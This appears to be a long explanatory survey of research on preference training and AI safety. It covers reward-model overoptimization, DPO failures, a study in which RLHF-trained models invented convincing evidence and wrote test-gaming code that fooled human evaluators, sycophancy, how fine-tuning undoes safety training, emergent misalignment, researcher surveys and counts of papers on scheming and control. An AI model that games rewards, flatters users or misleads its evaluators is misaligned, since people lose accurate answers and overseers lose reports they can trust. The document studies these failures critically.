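Measuring overoptimization in real models would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all at OpenAI, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with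 the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favorite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is different from the one that sets the penalty for drifting. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 answers would lower the score to 0.75. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

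Larger reward models and more comparisons produced better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so developers can't use it to work out how many comparisons are enough. The KL penalty, which developers use to prevent overoptimization, worked no better than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

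They expected a larger language model to exploit the reward model faster, but the 6-billion-parameter model exploited it no more than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, though the comparison covers only two sizes. Ji and colleagues' 2023 survey of alignment nevertheless cites the paper for the claim that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more.

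*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the "truth" in this experiment was itself a reward model, so applying the curves to human judgment requires a further assumption. NVIDIA's 2025 comparison of DPO variants found a similar pattern, but it also used a reward model as the judge. A flawed reward doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they favor bad answers that the model can find.

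### The same pattern without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit. The team came from three American universities and included two of DPO's inventors. They trained open Pythia models of three sizes on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

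Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. When β allowed a lot of drift, most models peaked only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but a simple quadratic curve in d fit about equally well. The problem was less severe with IPO and in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Correcting for length didn't solve it, so the models weren't only exploiting a preference for long answers.

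The statistics usually used to monitor training gave little warning that summary quality was declining. Among models of the same size, how accurately a model ranked the preference pairs was almost unrelated to how good its summaries were. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the training objective constrains a model. The objective concerns only the recorded answers, so a model can satisfy it while becoming more likely to write answers that nobody has compared. Their main experiments covered only one task and relied on GPT-4's judgment.

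Over-optimization also occurred with newer algorithms. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model for legal reasoning. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a larger test after training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

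Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating how uncertain a reward is, often by training several reward models. Developers can also keep collecting human feedback and retraining the reward model, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

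### Flattery and convincing mistakes

A reward model that perfectly predicted people's choices would still inherit their weaknesses, including a preference for answers that agree with them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model to be helpful made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Ji and colleagues cite another study in which larger models were more sycophantic.

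In Ren and colleagues' comparison of chat models, described earlier, the more capable models tended to do worse on the sycophancy test. This result from a different group supports the same conclusion, but it can't show that preference training was the cause. OpenAI provided better evidence of the cause in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

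Training could also make a model's mistakes harder to find, a more serious problem than flattery, which is usually easy to spot. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model could mislead people by instructing it to do so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model would also mislead people without being told to. Two of the researchers, including the first author, were at Tsinghua University, and the others were at Anthropic and three American universities.

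In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model of about the same size earned a reward for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people who checked programs by hand tended to write only two or three simple tests.

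The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved of their answers and programs more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong work that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
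| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the reading model invented evidence that people found more convincing, and it contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought to try. One detection method was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programming model.

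### The dispute over Wen's experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on its code but ended up disputing that conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They used computing resources from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that studies AI safety.

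The critics found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so the models couldn't determine which answer was right. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which they estimated was too little to answer about 87 percent of the questions. The critics' copies of the trained model each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

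Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer Llama model, the full passages and room for the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment. When they kept the newer setup but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. This makes the original result look fragile. It also weakens their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible, since the pattern disappeared even with the passages cut.

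*do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes the original team's reply that popular training software commonly cuts off long text and that people with limited time can't check a long document either. A reader objected that other papers often cite the study as a natural example of misalignment, a description that doesn't fit a model that couldn't see the question's source.

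The critics didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe. Their criticism therefore leaves in place the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained. The study is poor evidence about normal RLHF, but better evidence about a situation in which neither the model nor its judge can find the right answer, so training can reward only sounding right. That situation is less like how companies trained chatbots in 2024 than like what safety researchers fear from systems more capable than their supervisors.

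### How further training undoes alignment

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues asked whether alignment training changes a model deeply or only superficially. Lead author Jiaming Ji of Peking University had also led the 2023 survey. The team suggested that a model behaves a little like a spring. They expected later training on almost anything to erase the effects of alignment much faster than those of pretraining, because pretraining uses far more text.

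To test for resistance, researchers saved three copies of a model during instruction tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained the earlier copies on the later ones' answers, and the later copies on the earlier ones'. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when later copies were trained on earlier answers, though the gap was sometimes as small as 0.0002. The two directions used different answers, so some of the gap may arise only because the earlier answers were easier to predict.

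In their other test, which is closer to a safety problem, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe examples started out safest, but their safety declined fastest before leveling off. The initial drop was steeper for larger models (up to 7 billion parameters) and for models with more pretraining. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews gave the same results.

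Models revert only if someone trains them again. The experiments used examples of good answers instead of preference pairs, so they don't show whether RLHF or DPO would last longer. The practical worry is open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. On this evidence, adding more safety examples beforehand may not offer much protection.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, a group led by the nonprofit Truthful AI, found that training a model on one subject could make it behave badly on very different ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming.

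Nadaf (2026) cautions in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions. In the original experiment, 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent for 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

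Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with innocent-looking data such as aesthetic preferences. They disagree about why it happens. Among the explanations are these:

- The model already has an internal representation of a reckless or malicious character, and the training strengthens it.
- The model treats the examples as evidence about the intentions of whoever wrote them.
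- Behaving badly in general is a simpler and more stable way to fit the examples than behaving badly on one subject. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that supports this.
- The training wears away the model's earlier alignment, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes.

Erosion fits Ji's results, but it doesn't easily explain why nearly identical code does so much less damage when it comes with an educational purpose. Nadaf tested the idea that the model takes on a character. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers twice, with the speaker described first as dangerously reckless and then as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that difference during harmful training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to an untouched model raised the share to as much as 45.4 percent.

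These effects are large, but blocking the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was supposed to learn, so the method may simply have prevented learning from such data. Nadaf's model also didn't reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the educational version. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

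In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can yet decide between the explanations, because researchers have tested each with different models, data and software. At ETH Zürich, they trained eight open models on 13 datasets in the same way and measured eight kinds of behavior, from deception to discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways. Control models that learned harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so the test questions probably did not provoke the behavior. The team trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

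Emergent misalignment matters for catastrophic risk because it suggests that developers could change a model's behavior broadly while training it on a narrow task, and miss the change if they tested only that task. But a chatbot that sometimes gives vicious answers is still very different from a system that pursues a harmful plan.

### What preference research contributed

In 2023, before most of the experiments, 32 researchers led by Stephen Casper published the most ambitious attempt to connect these problems, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sorted the difficulties by whether they arise in the people who give feedback, in the reward model, or in the language model trained with it. People make mistakes or deliberately give misleading answers, a reward model is trained on only a small sample of behavior, and no single score can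 represent a society whose members disagree. *The Veto Variable* describes these difficulties as fundamental limitations, but Casper and colleagues thought better engineering could solve some of them.

Their framework has held up fairly well. Wen's results on misled evaluators, Gao's curves and the later work on DPO all fit within it. But because their paper is a review, it could identify possible problems without showing how common or serious they were.

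People who argue that preference research helped the study of catastrophic risk point mainly to the tools it provided. The table shows where the experiments came from and what they used.

| Experiment | Institutions | Kind of training | Borrowed from preference research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | InstructGPT's reward model and prompts |
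| Rafailov and colleagues (2024) | Stanford, UMass Amherst, UT Austin | DPO and similar methods | The methods, and comparisons of summaries |
| Wen and colleagues | Tsinghua, Anthropic, three American universities | Reinforcement learning | Chatbot Arena votes |
| Ji and colleagues (2024) | Peking University | Supervised | Safe and unsafe answers from a preference dataset |
| Betley and colleagues | Truthful AI and others | Supervised | None needed |

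Academics could run three of these experiments because the models, votes and comparisons were free to download. Without these resources, it would have been much harder to study over-optimization outside a company or to find out what was wrong with Wen's setup. The critics said a tight academic budget still limited what they could check, since each run took eight expensive GPUs about three days.

The skeptical view is that such papers are few and that most of their authors already cared about AI risk. The papers give this some support. Gao's paper, which came out a month before ChatGPT, discusses the dangerous misalignment of future systems, and Wen's ends with a warning about losing control without knowing it. The 2023 survey from Ji's group cites the risk of human extinction as a reason for alignment research. The results on undoing alignment and on emergent misalignment also depended less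 on preference training than on open models and cheap fine-tuning.

The 2024 paper on DPO is the best candidate for ordinary preference research leading academics to a safety problem, since two of its authors had helped invent DPO and were now studying its failures. But over-optimization also makes products worse, so a company that wants better summaries has as much reason to study it as someone worried about losing control of AI. The choice of topic therefore doesn't show which concern came first.

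## Researchers' views, collaborations and careers

Surveys from before and after ChatGPT should show whether chatbots made AI researchers more worried about catastrophe. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences what they expect from advanced AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the latest survey, which the project ran in December 2024 but published only in September 2026.

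### What AI researchers think about the risk

The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the main results of a survey by AI Impacts, which invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10 percent and an average of 18.3 percent. In 2023 the median answer to this question was 5 percent.

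This doubling could come from a fairly small change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few people change their answers. In 2024, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question gave a figure of at least 10 percent. If 25 of that 51 percent had given a lower figure, the median would have been below 10 percent.

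The comparison also depends on matching the questions' wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, one of which covered only the next 100 years. One version had a median of 10 percent and the others 5, so comparing the wrong versions could hide the increase. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to those of 2022. But each survey reached a new sample of researchers, so the median could have risen because different people answered.

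A bigger problem is that people who reply may differ from those who don't. When Grace (2024) summarized the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15 percent of those invited had taken part, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts had checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but that check can't detect a difference between worried and unworried people within a group. If the 90 percent who didn't reply in 2024 were half as likely as the others to put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited would be 28 percent instead of 51.

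Researchers' support for safety work changed mostly before ChatGPT. The table combines AI Impacts' surveys with *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in which machine-learning researchers answered a similar question. The last column gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Wanted more priority for safety research | Even chance of machines outdoing people |
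|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 47% | 2061 |
| *Ethics and Governance*, published in 2021 | – | 68% | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | About 70% | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey before ChatGPT came out and its 2023 survey almost a year afterward. Between the two, researchers brought forward their forecast by 12 years, but their support for safety research hardly changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also reports that researchers expected an AI system to be able to build a payment website from scratch by 2028.

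The flat share of researchers who want safety to get more priority may hide some change, because they were judging against the priority it had at the time. Safety's share of papers at the three leading conferences quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, so a researcher who wanted more in 2024 was asking for a larger effort than one who gave the same answer in 2022.

"More safety research" can also include work that isn't about catastrophes. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defined safety broadly enough to include making systems "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". InstructGPT fits that description well, so someone who asked for more safety research before ChatGPT could reasonably see the growth of preference training as what they had asked for. The survey's respondents reported only moderate familiarity with AI safety, on a scale from never having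 heard of it to having worked on it.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers, in an open-ended question, to name the one thing about AI that most worried them (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent).

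O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters. They argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain people are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts points out that different wordings produced similar answers, but this doesn't address the criticism, because respondents had to give a probability in every version.

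The open-ended question also doesn't show how likely respondents think extinction is, since a researcher can believe it has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The response rate was 7.6 percent, even lower than in the AI Impacts survey.

The two surveys agree more than their headline results suggest. Many researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but most don't treat it as their main concern. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 percent of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Thirty-four percent preferred faster global AI development over the next five years, and 34 percent preferred slower.

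None of these results separates people who work on preferences from other AI researchers. The results can't show whether training chatbots made anyone more worried, or whether worried people were more likely to choose that work.

### How many papers concern catastrophic risk

The topics of researchers' papers are better evidence of what they work on than their opinions are. In the two large counts of conference papers, four topics deal directly with catastrophic risk:

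- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with things like weapons or hacking.
- Research on scheming looks for models that hide their aims.
- Control research tries to prevent damage from a model even if the model is working against its developers.
- Biorisk research deals with help in making biological weapons.

| Topic | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
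|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biorisk | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 101 |
| Share of safety papers | 1.3% | 4.3% |

Silva and Oduro, who made the ten-conference count, were surprised that so little of the research addressed the harms at the center of the public case for AI safety. They counted 14 times as many papers on alignment training as on the four topics combined. In the other project, the ratio was between four and five to one.

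Part of the gap between 28 and 101 arises because the three-conference count also includes 2026, which supplied 43 percent of its safety papers, and most of these topics barely existed before 2023. But for the extra year to explain the whole gap, at least 73 of the 101 papers would have to date from 2026, even if all 28 of Silva and Oduro's papers came from the three shared conferences. The four topics' share of safety papers would then have risen from at most 2 percent before 2026 to at least 7 percent in that year.

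The two projects used different categories, which probably explains much of the remaining difference between their counts. Silva and Oduro had separate topics for general tests of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and for audits (13 papers). The other project had neither, so its classifier may have put some of those papers under dangerous-capability evaluations, the closest remaining topic and the one on which the counts differ most.

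Both totals leave out some work relevant to catastrophic risk. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, was an early safety concern and has more papers than all four topics combined. Adding papers on scalable oversight, monitoring, theories of ideal agents and models deliberately trained to have dangerous traits raises the totals to 199 papers (9 percent) in Silva and Oduro's count and 350 (15 percent) in the other. Some of those papers have little to do with catastrophe, so a reasonable figure probably lies between the narrow and broad totals.

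Both projects also assigned each paper only one main topic. They would probably classify a study of how models exploit a flawed reward model as alignment training, even if the researchers wrote it because they feared what a more capable system might do. The totals could therefore omit the experiments that connect preference training most closely to larger risks.

Other work is missing because it was never submitted to a conference's main program. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, workshop papers, company reports, journals and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. The other project seems to have left out those tracks too, since the two counts have almost the same number of accepted papers in 2024 at the conferences both cover (8,904 and 8,905).

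Researchers often publish work on current dangers as reports or posts because conferences are too slow. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, describes how METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI's invitation, investigated the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They published their findings the month after the attack became public. Staff at such organizations also need conference papers less than doctoral students do.

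The counts therefore understate the amount of catastrophic-risk research. They understate university research less, because much of the missing work comes from companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Academics who moved into this research but stayed at a university would usually still want conference papers.

### Who works with whom

Researchers can also move toward a subject by working with people who already study it. Roytburg and Miller examined collaboration on 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from their safety list rather than their ethics list, then used those scores to calculate one for each author. They linked coauthors, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection.

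In the results, 83.1 percent of the links were between two people on the same side, either safety or ethics. For every 100 links between the two sides, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics.

Roytburg and Miller say most collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one side. This is impossible under their own scoring rules. Someone counted as purely safety has written only pure safety papers, and someone counted as purely ethics has written only pure ethics papers, so the two groups can't have written any papers together. About 51 percent of the authors had mixed records, and Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each of them to the closer side.

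The method also produces some of the separation it measures. Two people who write a safety paper together both get a higher safety score from it, which makes them more likely to be put in the same group. The significance tests shuffled the labels or the links at random, so they don't correct for this. A fairer test would label each pair using only the papers they didn't write together. The division between safety and ethics is probably real, but the 83.1 percent figure may overstate it.

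Even if the 83.1 percent figure were perfectly accurate, it would be of little use for studying preference researchers. A professor who writes only about variants of DPO and one who writes only about scheming could both be classed as safety researchers, so the figure would be the same even if the two groups never worked together. Relabeling the papers by topic would make it possible to check whether links between preference and catastrophic-risk researchers became more common after 2022.

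Links between safety and ethics research may depend on very few people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of these links. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of links within either safety or ethics rose to 89.7 percent.

### Following people from topic to topic

None of these surveys and counts follows the same researchers over time, which is what we would need to know whether preference research led them toward catastrophic risk or away from it. Public records would be enough for a reasonable study:

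1. List everyone who published on RLHF, DPO or reward models in 2023 and 2024, including papers that the classifiers did not label as safety.
2. Choose a comparison group of people at a similar career stage who published on other language-model topics at the same conferences.
3. Collect both groups' papers from before 2023 and after 2024, including preprints and reports. Someone who doesn't know which group an author belongs to should label the topics.
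4. Compare how much the share working on catastrophic risk changed in each group.

The estimated effect is:

effect = (later share − earlier share, preference researchers) − (later share − earlier share, comparison group)

For example, suppose 1 percent of each group worked on catastrophic risk at first, and later 5 percent of the preference researchers and 3 percent of the others did. The effect would be two percentage points. Looking only at the preference researchers would give four points, two of which came from a change that affected both groups.

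Even then, preference researchers might have been more interested in AI risk to begin with, so their work might not account for the whole effect. The study would also need job histories, because people who join companies often publish less and could seem to have left research. To measure movement in the other direction, it could start with everyone who wrote safety papers before 2023 and count how many turned to product work.

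Until someone does this, there are only individual cases:

| People | Work on preferences | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Jiaming Ji's group at Peking University | A 2023 survey of alignment that covers preference training | Tested how easily further training undoes a model's safety training |
| Rafael Rafailov and another inventor of DPO | DPO | Studied how DPO and similar methods go wrong when training continues too long |
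| Geoffrey Irving | Started OpenAI's work on tuning language models with human feedback | Worked at Google DeepMind; now speaks publicly about extinction |
| Eric Mitchell and Archit Sharma | DPO | Joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Part of Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI | Early research on tuning language models | Applied the method to products and became a separate team |

The first three cases seem to support the idea that preference research leads people to consider larger risks, but each has an obvious weakness. Ji's group already cited the risk of human extinction in its 2023 survey. Irving compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania, but that doesn't establish when he formed this view or whether preference research influenced it. He gave it in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts and included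 a disproportionate number of safety staff. Rafailov's case fits the idea best, but its subject also matters to companies.

The cases of researchers moving away from safety are no clearer. A job at an AI company can involve safety research, so the moves by Mitchell and Sharma don't show that they turned away from it. Christiano's former colleagues did move from a safety project to products, but they worked at a company and moved before ChatGPT. The evidence lacks a documented case of an academic who came to preference training with no interest in catastrophic risk and became interested through the work, or of one who planned to study catastrophic risk and ended up improving chatbots.

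### The pipeline and diversion arguments

People who think preference research helps AI safety describe it as a pipeline into the field. A student who would never have applied to a safety program starts with DPO because it is popular and cheap to study. While learning to train models, the student sees them flatter users or exploit errors in a reward. Some students then wonder what a more capable system would do in the same situation, and they already have the skills to investigate. Christiano had a similar hope for RLHF.

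One objection is that the same skills are at least as useful to companies that want a better chatbot, and those companies pay well. Another is that very few people seem to move from preference research to catastrophic-risk research, since papers on the four catastrophic-risk topics are still rare. Supporters can reply that so many people have worked on preferences that even a small fraction of them would matter to such a small field.

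According to the diversion argument, preference research draws away people who would otherwise have worked on catastrophic risk. A student who wants to prevent a disaster looks for alignment work, finds that most of the available projects involve making chatbots more popular, and takes one. Because everyone calls the project alignment, neither the student nor the supervisor notices that they have dropped the original problem. David Krueger's complaint about the broader meaning of "alignment" supports this part of the argument.

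The growth of preference alignment research probably diverted few people from catastrophic-risk research, because few were working on it. Safety papers were rare before ChatGPT, and many of them were about image classifiers or interpretability. Most people who later wrote about direct preference optimization (DPO) would probably have worked on some other part of language modeling instead.

That reply works better for established researchers than for new ones. AI Impacts' 2024 survey suggests that about half of the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more, yet the four topics account for about 0.2 percent of all papers at the three leading conferences. Those who think preference training diverts researchers can argue that many of them would have worked on catastrophic risk if it hadn't offered an easier way to feel they were helping.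 But the gap has other plausible causes. Catastrophic-risk research can require access to private models, often has no agreed measure of success, and may be harder to publish. Some researchers may also think the risk is serious but not want to spend their careers on it.

The two arguments are compatible, because some people could be drawn in while others are drawn away:

net change = (preference researchers × share drawn in) − (people who would have worked on catastrophic risk × share drawn away)

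Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 5,000 preference researchers and 1 percent of them move to catastrophic risk because of their work, a gain of 50 people. If preference research also draws away 20 percent of 200 people who would otherwise have worked on catastrophic risk, the loss is 40 and the net gain is 10. If only 0.5 percent of the preference researchers move, there is a net loss of 15. Whether the field gains or loses people therefore depends on rates that nobody has measured. A simple count also ignores experience, and losing one experienced researcher could matter more than gaining several beginners.

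AI ethics researchers make a similar complaint about catastrophic-risk research, that concern about speculative disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Both complaints are strongest if total effort is fixed, so that one subject can grow only at another's expense.

The conference counts don't fit the strictest version of that assumption. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, even though safety grew much faster. Research on scheming and dangerous capabilities also grew from almost nothing while preference training became popular, though it might have grown faster without competition from preference research.

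## Comparison with adversarial robustness, fairness and safe reinforcement learning

Other subjects had brought large numbers of academics to questions about whether AI is safe years before ChatGPT. Researchers took up adversarial examples from about 2014, and fairness, explainability and safe reinforcement learning from about 2016. If researchers in these fields also replaced a broad concern with a narrow task they could measure, we don't need demand for chatbots to explain why preference researchers did the same.

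### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Security researchers were studying such inputs by 2004, because spammers wanted to get past automatic filters. Interest grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice could make a good image classifier mislabel a picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this surprising result about neural networks, rather than a concern about security, motivated much of the research that followed.

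In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed a simple version of the problem. The attacker receives an image x with the correct label y and looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

maximize L(x + δ, y), where no part of δ is larger than ε

L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. A typical ε is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A defense's score is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly.

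These rules made research cheap because such a small change doesn't turn a cat into a dog, so researchers could keep the original label instead of paying someone to label the new image. The rules also made it easy to rank people's work. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest whose organizers ran every attack against every defense, then ranked attacks by how often they fooled a defense and defenses by how many images they labeled correctly.

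Goodfellow had hoped that solutions to this toy problem would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 they mostly hadn't. Gilmer and colleagues, a team from Google Brain and Princeton that included Goodfellow, found well over fifty papers on defenses that followed the same rules, usually citing security as the reason. The team looked for a real product that someone would need to attack with unnoticeable changes to its inputs, and couldn't find one.

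Many papers warned that a slightly altered stop sign could make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it instead. People who illegally stream boxing matches do alter the video to escape automatic detection, but they make obvious changes, such as cropping, because their viewers don't mind.

A defense against tiny changes to images could make a system easier to attack. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 percent of ordinary images. An attacker who submits ordinary images until one is mislabeled will need 20 attempts on average. If the defense raises that error rate to 10 percent, the attacker will need only 10. Many of the defenses that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the error rate on ordinary images.

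They also tested the best defense available for handwritten digits. Nobody had beaten it under the standard rules, but it failed every time when they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing random lines across the image usually fooled it within about six attempts, although a person could still read the digit. The defense's inventors had never claimed that it would resist such changes, so the result mainly suggested that their work had little to do with realistic attackers.

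Goodfellow disagreed with part of his own paper. He considered small changes a useful subject for basic research, and thought developers should estimate how often attackers would appear and use that estimate to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack. He calculated that replacing an undefended model with one published defense made sense only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

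Goodfellow also co-wrote a fuller reply, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. They accepted that the standard rules were "highly limited" but thought the problem was worth solving first, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. They also gave reasons for studying it that don't depend on attackers. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure, while a search for the worst case may find it. Classifiers that matched people on ordinary pictures could also do no better than guess on altered ones, which suggested that they made decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

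I find this a good defense of the research problem but not of the security claims that Gilmer's team had criticized.

 The reply explains why a low score is bad news, but a high score still doesn't show that a product is safe.

Even under the standard rules, researchers struggled to tell whether a defense worked. They usually could not find the worst possible change exactly, and testing with a weak attack makes a defense look strong. By 2018, later work had shown that 18 proposed defenses were less robust than their inventors reported. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini said he still believed in the research but worried about how many broken defenses leading conferences were accepting. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defense accepted by a major security conference whose claims no longer held after one line of code was corrected.

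The field kept growing anyway. Carlini (2018) kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019 and 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University continued the list and found another 2,806 papers in the following year, or about 240 a month, compared with an average of at most about 180 a month between 2019 and 2025. Waseda's software may use looser criteria than Carlini did, but the counts show no sign of a collapse.

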